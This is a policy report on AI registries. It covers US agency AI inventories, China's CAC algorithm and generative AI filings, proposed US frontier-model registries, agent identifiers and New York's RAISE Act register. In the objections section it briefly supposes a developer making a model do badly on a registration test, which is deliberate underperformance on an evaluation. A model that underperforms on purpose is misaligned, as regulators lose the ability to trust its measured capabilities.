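The "high-impact" label matters more than most fields in the US inventory, because agencies must either apply minimum safeguards to uses with that label or end those uses. As in the EU, the organization that would have to do the extra work decides whether the label applies.

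Under President Biden, stricter rules applied to AI that could "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. The Trump administration narrowed the rules to AI that serves as the "principal basis" for those outcomes. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of the entries with the old risk labels, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of those 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other entries gained the high-impact label.

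Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to tell when AI informs a human decision. An FBI tool that sorts incoming threats raises the same problem as software that ranks CVs, because an agent may never read the reports at the bottom of the list.

Even among deployed uses that agencies labeled high-impact, Brookings found that more than 85 percent of entries lacked some of the required information on safeguards. Readers can't tell from an empty field whether the safeguard is missing or just unreported. Around the time the rules on safeguards took effect in April 2026, several agencies edited their entries, some adding detail and others removing the high-impact label.

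### Lists compiled by outsiders

In February 2023 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, launched its own register of more than 40 automated tools in government, which it had found through freedom of information requests, contracts and other documents. The official repository had only just published its first six reports, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. The charity's list gave a much better idea of what was in use because it was not limited to organizations that had volunteered for a pilot.

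*Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a survey for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), includes repositories from universities, civil society groups and private organizations. One of its case studies, by Arriagada and Garrido (2024), covers a repository of Chilean public algorithms at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez.

An independent list can also help to estimate how many tools the official one lacks. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose an official register contains 100 tools, campaigners have found 40, and 10 are on both lists. The register has caught a quarter of the campaigners' tools. If it has caught a quarter of all tools, the total is

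N = (100 × 40) / 10 = 400

The estimate depends on the two lists being independent, and they rarely are. Well-known tools are likely to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. If campaigners look for tools that departments haven't disclosed, the lists will overlap less, which makes the estimate too high. Both lists also need to use the same definition of a tool.

Outsiders also have incomplete information. A contract proves that a department bought a tool, but not that it still uses it, and software that officials write themselves may leave no contract at all. Departments can also refuse requests for information on security or commercial grounds. Even so, each of the 30 unmatched tools in the example would give a journalist or member of parliament a specific question to ask, which is more useful than a general suspicion that the register is incomplete.

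### Who reads the registers

The Dutch register is meant to show citizens how the government uses algorithms in decisions that affect people and organizations, according to the health ministry's memo. There is little evidence that many citizens read such registers, and the known readers are mostly professionals. According to Brookings, the combined US list is the basis of most research and journalism on federal AI use, even though the 2023 and 2024 versions lacked the identification numbers needed to follow a project from year to year.

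These readers notice changes. Friedler told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs' 2024 inventory described how the department protected veterans from inappropriate uses of AI, and that the 2025 version left out much of this detail. She acknowledged that the department might still have the same protections, but said the omission had left her much less confident. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, cited the growing number of inventory entries as good news about AI adoption. An agency that wants to please the White House might therefore be tempted to list too much, whereas a factory has an incentive to report less pollution.

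A person with a complaint usually needs an explanation of their own case, which a register can't provide. Open State Foundation's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024), a summary of a rating model for algorithmic transparency, describes a Mr. de Blauw, who thinks the official valuation of his home is too high. The municipality tells him it can do nothing because the computer calculated it that way. He could learn from a register entry that his municipality uses a valuation algorithm, and perhaps what data goes into it, but he would still need someone to explain the figure for his own house.

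Government officials may be the most neglected readers of these registers. Two units of the IRS had separate AI tools that analyzed the same tax form for possible audit issues. One of the units had started work on its tool before the agency had an AI inventory. Its staff told GAO that an inventory would have let them consider building on an existing tool, and that they might have saved the time and money they spent on a newer one. The agency also had at least six tools for extracting data from paper tax forms, which five units had acquired from different suppliers. Even after the IRS had an inventory, its central reviews of new projects did not include checking the inventory for similar ones.

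## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI services

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must file it with the government, and officials test it before they accept the filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs this procedure alongside an older and easier one for algorithms in general. Most registrants are private companies, which have more to lose than the public bodies in the American, British and Dutch registers because they may have no product to sell without an accepted filing.

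### The algorithm filing

The older procedure began in March 2022 with a regulation on recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products that each user sees. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning that it could influence what large numbers of people think or do. These translations are the ones used in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The provider has ten working days after launch to report its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public. It must also carry out a security assessment.

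In January 2023 the filing duty expanded to "deep synthesis", which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes as the use of AI to generate synthetic media such as deepfakes. These rules treat a company that serves users separately from one that supplies the technology to others. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and again for its business products, so the model has two entries.

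The first 30 public entries appeared in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that most were a single page with six short answers and almost no meaningful detail. The social network Weibo described how it ranks popular searches roughly like this:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

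An outsider could have guessed this. Nobody could reproduce a ranking from the formula without knowing the coefficient and how Weibo measures each kind of popularity.

CAC itself receives considerably more. Sheehan and Du downloaded the manual for registrants and studied its screenshots. Companies had to name every training dataset, whether their own or open-source, and say where it came from. They also had to state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload the security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual mentioned further sections on the algorithm's strategy and risks but didn't show them. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the government would also get the code, as some observers had assumed it would.

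### The generative AI filing

China issued rules for generative AI services in July 2023. Their article on filing largely repeats the 2022 duties, but officials also set up a second procedure, which a reader of the law would not expect and which is much harder to get through. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a generative AI product needs both filings, one with the central CAC and the other with its provincial office. Research models and software that a company uses only internally are exempt.

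Bit Wise describes the usual sequence. After the algorithm filing, the company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labeling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts through which officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said that CAC had outsourced this testing. If the officials don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, until they are satisfied. The lawyers contradicted one another on several points, including whether provincial offices ran their own tests or just forwarded the documents to Beijing.

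Filing a newly developed model usually takes two to five months, according to *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's study of more than 6,000 published records. In Beijing, individual guidance for companies had reduced the average to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a license. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The evidence supports Sheehan's view for public chatbots, because officials get access before launch and can keep a product offline by not accepting its filing.

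CAC tests the product before it goes on sale, unlike ECHA under Europe's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals. The test gives CAC direct evidence of how the model answers questions, but not of whether the company has listed all its training data.

Companies can always try again, so none formally fails, and the government publishes only successful filings. A model missing from the published filings may therefore be stuck in testing, or its developer may never have applied. The news site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45 percent had completed the filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may not have intended to offer them to the public.

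### How many entries there are

The latest figures for generative AI come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated November 20. The figures for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the figures for 2024 are those totals minus the 2025 additions. The last column counts products that use a model someone else has already filed.

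| Date | Generative AI services filed | Products registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Algorithm filings are more numerous, but the counts are older. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* collected 3,234 deep synthesis records up to April 2025. Qian's 6,000 records run to November 2025 and combine deep synthesis with generative AI services, so deep synthesis probably accounts for about 5,000 of them. Neither figure includes recommendation algorithms.

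Until recently, researchers had to assemble such totals from several places. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published algorithm filings on one website, while provincial offices announced generative AI filings on their WeChat accounts and the CAC compiled them from time to time. On November 9, 2026, the CAC opened a single site for submitting and searching algorithm, generative AI and blockchain service filings, according to its notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

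### Products built on a filed model

A company that builds a travel assistant on someone else's filed model can register the product with the local CAC office instead of repeating the full procedure. These registrations now outnumber full filings, by 224 to 133 in September and October 2026.

AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, says in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that the full procedure applies to companies that develop, fine-tune or independently run a model. Qian, however, groups products that run on a company's own copy of an unmodified open-source model with those that call a model over the internet. This disagreement matters because many companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's open models in 2025. If AppInChina is right, two companies could offer the same chatbot built on the same model and face different procedures because only one ran the model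 itself. Treating them differently has some logic, since a company that runs its own copy can also remove the original developer's filters.

The lighter route is not especially quick. Qian puts the usual review at two to three months.

Once a product is live, its provider must display the underlying model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page. Unlike the EU's database of high-risk systems, these notices let users check whether their app depends on a faulty model, but finding every affected product would still require searching many pages.

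The system is much worse at tracking changes to the model itself. Qian found that each family of models generally has one entry, so DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 both count as "DeepSeek". The law requires companies to file changes, and a few developers filed their updates in 2022 and 2023, but the practice never spread. In September and October 2026, CAC announced a change to only one existing entry, while developers kept releasing new versions.

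New devices seem to get more attention in the filing system than new model versions. Apple's generative AI service was among seven for phones that completed the filing in July 2026, according to Sina Tech's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Apple completed another filing in November to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The public record therefore shows when Apple's service is extended to new kinds of device, but it wouldn't show that DeepSeek had replaced its model with a far more capable one. Regulators may know more, since Bit Wise heard that they stay in touch with companies after launch.

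### App stores, campaigns and subsidies

Companies that don't comply with the deep synthesis rules risk removal from Chinese app stores, according to Digital Watch's *487 new AI algorithms from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent approved in China*. App stores are a convenient place to enforce a registry, because a few stores can check for a filing number before millions of people install an app. This works less well for websites, which don't need a store's approval.

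In April 2026 CAC began a national campaign against abuses in AI applications. Its targets included unfiled models, weak content filters, deliberately corrupted training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. By early July, officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They had also removed nine open-source datasets and taken more than 1,300 AI goods off sale. Beijing's office took down a batch of apps and accounts, and Huawei added a check for filings and AI labels to its app store. CAC also opened a special channel for public complaints.

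The 14,000 products are more than six times the number on the two generative AI lists at the end of October. This suggests that many products operate without an entry, but it doesn't show how many, because CAC didn't separate missing filings from other violations and some of the 14,000 may have been registered.

A company with a popular chatbot could easily afford the fines, so they are a minor threat compared with losing its users. The 2022 regulation set them at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) for companies that failed to file and refused to correct this, or in other serious cases. It also let the authorities revoke a filing that a company had obtained with false documents.

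Local governments pay companies to file. Qian found dozens of cities offering one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing, and Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The largest rewards are 50 times the maximum fine. Cities also treat the number of filings as a measure of success. Beijing's municipal government advertised more than 200 filed models, or 30 percent of the national total, in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

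The rewards probably lead to some filings that a fine would not. They also make the registry a poor measure of innovation, because a company may file a minor model or choose its location to collect the money. Five provinces and cities account for over 80 percent of the generative AI services in Qian's data. This is partly because engineers and investors were already there, but richer places can also pay larger rewards.

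### What outsiders can learn

According to Trivium, CAC publishes each generative tool's registration number, approval date, name, owner and province, and sometimes a very brief description. The records also show whether a tool serves businesses or consumers and, for consumer tools, which app or website contains it. They contain no test results or description of the training data.

Even with so few fields, researchers can learn about the industry by compiling thousands of filings. Trivium estimated that state-affiliated bodies had registered about 22 percent of the tools and foreign companies 0.5 percent. Qian saw the effect of DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. Filings of products built on existing models rose about three months after the release, and filings of newly developed models rose after about six. These delays are roughly what one would expect if companies reacted at once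 and then waited for officials.

But the entries contain little about any single product. Trivium counted 66 entries from Alibaba and its affiliates and three from DeepSeek. The records of 971 tools included the term "large model", and Trivium suspected that most were lightly adapted copies of well-known models. Readers can't confirm this from the registry, which also doesn't show how many people use each tool.

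### What the state learns

Sheehan and Du thought the algorithm registry could be valuable to the government even though its public pages were nearly empty. Before it existed, officials didn't know which facts they were missing. With a rough picture of the important algorithms, they would know where to ask for more, much as the state had gradually learned to control the internet and social media after a clumsy start. The later procedure for generative AI supports this view, because officials went from reading companies' descriptions to testing the models themselves.

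CAC officials may not have understood the information they received. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the officials. Officials also can't tell from a list of datasets how a model will behave, which even its developers often can't predict.

The less favorable assessment is that the system mainly helps the state control what people read. The generative AI rules require output to reflect "core socialist values", and companies must hand over their lists of blocked keywords. Everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected the tests to focus on content, though CAC doesn't publish what it tests. Sheehan and Du contrast the registry with model cards, short public documents in which developers often report how well a model works for different groups of people. Chinese citizens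 can't use the registry to check for bias, and the government decides what counts as a risk.

The two assessments are compatible, since a state can learn a lot about AI models in order to censor them. Officials could also use the same test accounts to look for other dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and Bit Wise saw this as a possible basis for governing more capable AI. That would require different tests, more expertise, and time that the staff may not have. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering the full procedure only for high-risk models. CAC had accepted 190 filings by that August, and has accepted more than a thousand since.

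## Proposals for a national registry of frontier models

The main American proposals for a registry of AI models would require developers to describe their most advanced models to the government. Developers could then release the models without waiting for approval. This is much lighter than China's process, in which the internet regulator tests a chatbot before accepting the developer's filing.

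Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national registry in 2023 and suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would send descriptions but keep the models and training data themselves. An office in the US Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive answers could lose its registration, and using its model would then be illegal. A year later, McKernon and colleagues worked out a detailed design.

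### What a developer would file

Under the 2024 design, a developer would register a model before giving the public access to it. Earlier registration would give officials more warning, but developers couldn't yet describe the finished model, and many experimental models are never released. McKernon and colleagues admit that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it.

A model would qualify if it met any one of four conditions, which they offer as examples:

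- at least 10^26 computing operations in training;
- at least 10^14 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data;
- at least 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, active while it runs;
- at least 10^23 operations, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if tests show that it makes such work easier.

They chose the numbers to leave out every model released before 2024. The developer would then report the following.

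| Subject | Content of the entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, address, contacts and the model's status on the market |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10 percent, and the average number active in use |
| Computing power | Operations used in training and later fine-tuning, to within 10 percent, and the capacity of the computer clusters |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5 percent, and types of data chosen from a list |
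| Design | Enough for an expert to tell the model from similar ones, but too little to copy it |
| Tests | Methods and results of whatever tests the developer has run |
| Security | Protection of the model, its code and its data |
| Use | Main purpose, other known uses, and which parts the public can download |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release and when it would report an incident |

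No particular test is compulsory, because McKernon and colleagues considered the science of testing too immature. Their summary also lists the origin of the training data, but their detailed recommendations leave it out at first. They expected developers to fight such a requirement because it could expose them to copyright lawsuits.

### Model families and updates

Developers release new versions so often that a full entry for each would create a lot of paperwork. McKernon and colleagues would therefore let a developer group similar versions into a family, much as US drug regulators let one filing cover several doses of the same medicine. The entry would describe the most capable version. A new version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the previous best by a set margin, such as 20 percent, in size, training operations, data or a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would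 report only the new version's name. A family would have an age limit, which McKernon and colleagues put at two years in one passage and three in another.

To discourage developers from putting everything they make into one family, all versions in a family would have to meet the strictest requirement that applied to any of them.

The 20 percent rule has a loophole if officials compare each version with the one before. A developer could increase training operations by 19 percent four times without ever making a full submission, even though the final version would have used about twice as many operations as the first (1.19^4 ≈ 2). Officials could close the loophole by comparing each version with the most recent one that had a full entry.

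Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, is a harder problem. As McKernon and colleagues point out, it usually takes little computing power but can greatly change a model's behavior. A version that became much better at planning cyberattacks after 5 percent more training might need only a new name, unless testing revealed the change. They concede that reliable tests for such changes did not yet exist.

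The developer would have to confirm or correct each entry twice a year. The registry's proponents thought that quarterly reports, which the Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024, would be too burdensome and that annual updates would leave entries out of date. Fixed dates improve on REACH's original, vague duty to update, but a developer could still confirm an old entry without rereading it.

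### Secrecy, fines and the duty on buyers

Only approved officials would see the entries, though the public could check whether a model was registered. McKernon and colleagues worry that open entries could expose trade secrets and test results that might help criminals. They also count less public scrutiny and less resistance from developers as advantages. These may make a registry easier to establish, but they hardly show that secrecy would make it better. Secrecy also depends on good security, and they cite a breach discovered in 2015 in which intruders stole 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office.

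Developers that failed to comply would pay either a daily fine or an unspecified share of their annual turnover. McKernon and colleagues have more confidence in a duty on business users to check that the models they use are registered, with fines for those that don't. This resembles existing rules that require employers to check that new workers may legally work and banks to verify their customers' identities. Each registered model would have a unique identifier and a digital certificate. Businesses would get six to twelve months to prepare.

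*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) suggests that a buyer's software might check a model's registration every time it used the model over the internet. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration and quickly halt use of the model. This would work less well for a model that people have already downloaded, since they could skip the check and keep using it.

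The duty has another weakness. Models below the threshold don't need to register, and the numbers needed to check whether a model is below it are often secret. A buyer who can't find a model in the registry can't tell whether the developer has broken the law or the model is too small to require registration. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to give customers a contractual guarantee, but the buyer would then be relying on the developer's word again.

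### What the design takes from REACH

McKernon and colleagues cite REACH as a broad registry that records what a product is for, and as a precedent for publishing safety information while keeping a chemical's full composition secret. They don't mention the poor quality of REACH files, although German researchers had published evidence of it six years earlier.

The proposed registry largely leaves the same problem of finding errors unsolved. It has no equivalent of the European agency's compliance check and sets no minimum share of entries to examine, though audits could be added later. Errors would be subject to fines, but the design includes no routine way to detect them. A buyer who looked up a model would learn only that an entry exists. Because the entries are secret, no journalist could do what ProPublica did with Boeing's chromium figures.

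Some of the numbers would be fairly easy to check, however. Suppose a developer reports a cluster that can perform 10^20 operations a second and typically runs at 40 percent of capacity. It would reach 10^26 operations after

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If the developer had trained a model on the whole cluster for 90 days and reported 5 × 10^25 operations, its figure would be about a sixth of the true total. But the proposed form has no field for training time. Officials would need to add one, and preferably confirm the answer with the company that owns the computers.

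Written descriptions are harder to verify, and McKernon and colleagues expect some developers to keep them vague. But officials would have far fewer entries to review than Europe's chemicals agency does, so they could read every one.

### Objections to registration

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, is the most thorough critique. Cuéllar co-wrote both this critique and the 2023 proposal, so supporters and critics are closer in their views than they might appear.

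Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators can write criteria that pick out the risky models. Researchers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, so officials would apply a capability test inconsistently. Size and computing power are easier to measure, but better training methods can give a small model abilities that used to require a large one. Hadfield answers that she and her coauthors set the threshold at the point where governments stop knowing what developers are building, not where risk begins. This is a good reason to register the most advanced models first, but it also means that a model's absence from the registry is not evidence that it is safe.

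Another worry is that a registry would have too many entries to check. When Guha and colleagues wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 120,000 models. If even a small share had to register, officials might miss both errors and the entries that mattered most. Proponents would therefore set a high threshold and group models into families to reduce paperwork. So far, few models would meet such a threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a tally by the research group Epoch AI of 30 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level McKernon and colleagues suggest. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months, so the list could grow quickly.

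Even a short list needs enforcement. Guha and colleagues describe a study of US clinical trials, whose sponsors must report their results to a federal database. Almost 55 percent of the sampled trials broke the reporting rules. Violators faced possible penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone.

Developers might also design their models to avoid the rules. When the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made slower ones that fell just below the limit. An AI developer could stop training just short of the threshold, or make a model do badly on a test that decides whether it must register. Several thresholds help, because a developer that uses more data to reduce computing power may cross the data threshold instead. The duty on buyers would hurt a developer that ignored the law, but not one that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.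 Guha and colleagues note that such avoidance can be harmless if the developer actually builds a less dangerous model.

No US agency has authority over all of AI. Registries in several agencies would scatter the information, while a central registry would need new powers and staff with many kinds of expertise. The proponents want a single office inside government, where officials would learn about the technology by running the registry. That is probably the right choice, but it isn't an obvious one, since the 2023 proposal gives three possible locations for the registry.

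Finally, registration could reduce what governments know. Much of the public's understanding of large models comes from independent researchers and open-source developers, and Guha and colleagues fear that heavy requirements would slow their work. Proponents reply that developers would report only what they already know, and few universities can afford to train a model above the threshold. The proposed ban on using unregistered models is a bigger threat to research. The 2023 version covered individuals as well as companies, so a researcher who tested an unregistered foreign model would have broken the law. Hadfield now proposes applying it to commercial buyers, which would remove most of this problem.

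Guha and colleagues also see benefits in registration, and suggest that developers register their tests in advance, as drug companies do with clinical trials. This would make it harder for a developer to report only the flattering results, a practice the 2024 design does little to prevent.

### Counting the entries for one model

The number of entries in a registry depends on what the registry counts. Suppose developer A trains a model, version 1.0, and later releases versions 1.1 and 1.2. It sells access to its models but has no products of its own. Firm B fine-tunes version 1.1 on legal documents and builds three products on the result: a contract checker, a research assistant and a chatbot for tenants.

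| Unit | Entries | What the count hides |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1, or 2 if fine-tuning makes B a developer | Which models exist and when they change |
| Model family | 1, or 2 if B's version starts its own family | Differences between versions |
| Version | 4, including B's | What people use each version for |
| Product | 3 | The model that all three share, versions 1.0 and 1.2, and developer A |

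None of the four counts shows how many people use the model.

Suppose researchers discover that version 1.1 gives dangerously wrong answers about evictions, but versions 1.0 and 1.2 don't. With a list of developers, officials would know whom to call. A list of families may include test results only for version 1.2, the most capable, and those results look fine. A list of products would include three tools from firm B, with no sign that they have the same fault. With a list of versions, officials can find 1.1, but they can trace the fault to B only if B's entry names the version B started from.

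The model version is the best unit of registration for safety, because a test result for one version may not hold for the next, just as a result for one form of a chemical may not hold for its nanoscale form. But a list of versions is useful only if developers keep it up to date, and each product's entry would have to name the version the product runs on. New York has chosen to register developers instead, which is much easier to administer.

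### Why a computing threshold goes out of date

A threshold based on training operations is practical for a law because developers can calculate the number from their hardware and the length of training, and they know in advance whether they will cross it. But the number measures the computation used to train a model, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation.

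McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. At the faster rate, if a model needs C operations today, an equally capable model t months later needs

C × 2^(−t/8)

After 24 months, the computation needed to match a given model would fall to 2^(−3), or one eighth, of the original amount. A developer could then match a model that took 10^26 operations with only 1.25 × 10^25, and wouldn't have to register it under that threshold. Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing four- to fivefold a year, according to an Epoch AI article cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. After two years at that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be about a sixteenth to a twenty-fifth of the size of the new largest run.

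Officials would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same abilities but raise it to keep covering only the most advanced models, so no single threshold can do both for long. Concern about dangerous abilities is a reason to lower it, while Hadfield's argument about what governments can't see is a reason to raise it as officials learn more.

The threshold can also miss abilities that a model gains after training. Developers can count the operations used in fine-tuning, as the 2024 design requires, but customers can also improve results by writing better instructions or connecting a model to other software. According to a critique published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), powerful systems now combine several models, and their abilities depend partly on the computing power used to run them.

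The effect of computing power at run time can be large. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a piece of software on 1 percent of its attempts, and its user can tell when an attempt has worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is

1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent

A user with a larger computing budget can make a model far more useful, or more dangerous, without training it further. The model's registry entry wouldn't change, because the model itself is the same.

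### A bill to register developers

In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. It would create a national registry of developers instead of models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a developer would have to register if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over the previous three years, had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A new under secretary of commerce would keep the registry, which would be public. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day.

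Registered developers would also need an annual independent audit. This improves on the earlier proposals, but the auditors would check whether a company followed its own safety framework, not whether it had reported a model's size or abilities correctly. The bill would also make large developers report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The 2024 design would not register those models until release.

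The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the operations used in the original training run together with those used in any later fine-tuning. It isn't clear whether developer A's operations would count toward firm B's total in the example. If so, a few hours of fine-tuning could make B a frontier developer, which would have to publish reports on its models. B still wouldn't have to register unless it met the revenue and spending thresholds.

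The under secretary would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes this restriction and predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". The restriction is odd because, under the bill, the under secretary must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a computing threshold.

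The House sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### Registries of AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, such as booking travel or writing software. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability, explains why it is hard to say what counts as one agent. Agents can copy themselves, split and merge. What looks like a single agent is often a group of running copies based on several models. For example, an AI research assistant might start 50 copies to answer one question and shut them down a minute later. A registry could reasonably count these as 50 agents or as one.

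Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose identifiers for AI agents that work like license plates. Each agent would register with a private registry that knew which person or company was responsible for it. Anyone the agent harmed could trace the responsible party through the registry, but the identifier alone would reveal little. The system would have to handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years, and record which agents came from which.

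Businesses could decide whether to ask for an identifier, with stricter rules for activities such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. Identifiers would help trace the owner of an agent that caused harm by accident. Criminals wouldn't register their agents, and would have trouble only where someone insisted on seeing an identifier.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a voluntary, tiered registry with incentives for owners to register their AI agents. In the basic tier, an agent would only get an identifier. Owners who supplied more information would gain legal protections, and those in the top tier would post a bond. Such a scheme might help insurers, but a government couldn't rely on a voluntary list to learn which agents exist.

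A 2026 guide on agents from China's internet regulator calls for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared abilities and compliance certificates, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's database of high-risk systems probably misses most agents because it covers only certain uses.

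Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu also want each agent to have a profile that lists the models it runs on. If the profile named the exact version, officials who found a fault in a model could look up the agents that depended on it.

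## New York's register of frontier developers, and related US and EU rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require the largest AI developers to register with the state from January 1, 2027. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. She objected in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that rewrote much of the act and brought it much closer to a 2025 California law.

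### What a developer files

The register is set out in section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). A large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York only if it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the state's costs. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

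The disclosure statement contains:

- the developer's identity and every name it does business under;
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices;
- its main owners;
- three people whom officials can contact.

Which owners a developer must list depends on whether it is publicly traded. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only owners of 50 percent or more. The higher threshold makes some sense because federal securities law already requires large shareholders of public companies to identify themselves.

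Nothing in the statement describes a model, because the register is a list of firms.

A statement lasts two years. The developer must renew it sooner if ownership of the model changes or if any of the reported information changes materially. A new investor with a 5 percent stake would probably count as a material change, but a new model wouldn't. A developer could therefore release ten models in two years without making its entry inaccurate. The act also sets no specific deadline for early renewal. The EU left a similar gap in its rules on updating chemical files and took 13 years to fix it.

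The register may later include more information. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", meaning the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the state's Department of Financial Services. Another section of the law lets DIGIT write rules for additional reporting. DIGIT could probably use these powers to ask for a list of models, though a developer might object that the legislature had already decided what the statement should contain.

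DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements, without their contact details. It isn't clear whether the list will include the developers' owners. The act exempts some other filings from public records requests, but the exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements, so a journalist could at least ask for one.

Registrants pay for the whole system in "pro rata shares", but the act doesn't specify whether to divide the cost equally, by revenue or in some other way. If ten developers split a cost of $4 million a year equally, each would pay $400,000. If two of the ten failed to register, the other eight would pay $500,000 each, which would give them a good reason to tell DIGIT about the missing two. Few registries give registrants an incentive like that.

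### Who doesn't have to register

Most companies that sell AI products won't appear on the list. DWT points out that a company isn't a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds on models that others have trained. Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt when they do academic research.

The revenue test also excludes some developers that train frontier models. A company that raised billions from investors and trained a model above the computing threshold wouldn't have to register if it sold nothing. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028.

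In late October 2026 two New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, a bill that would address the first of these gaps. It would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Spending is a better test here than revenue because it measures how much a company is building rather than how well it sells.

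### What a year without filing would cost

The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to

365 × $1,000 = $365,000

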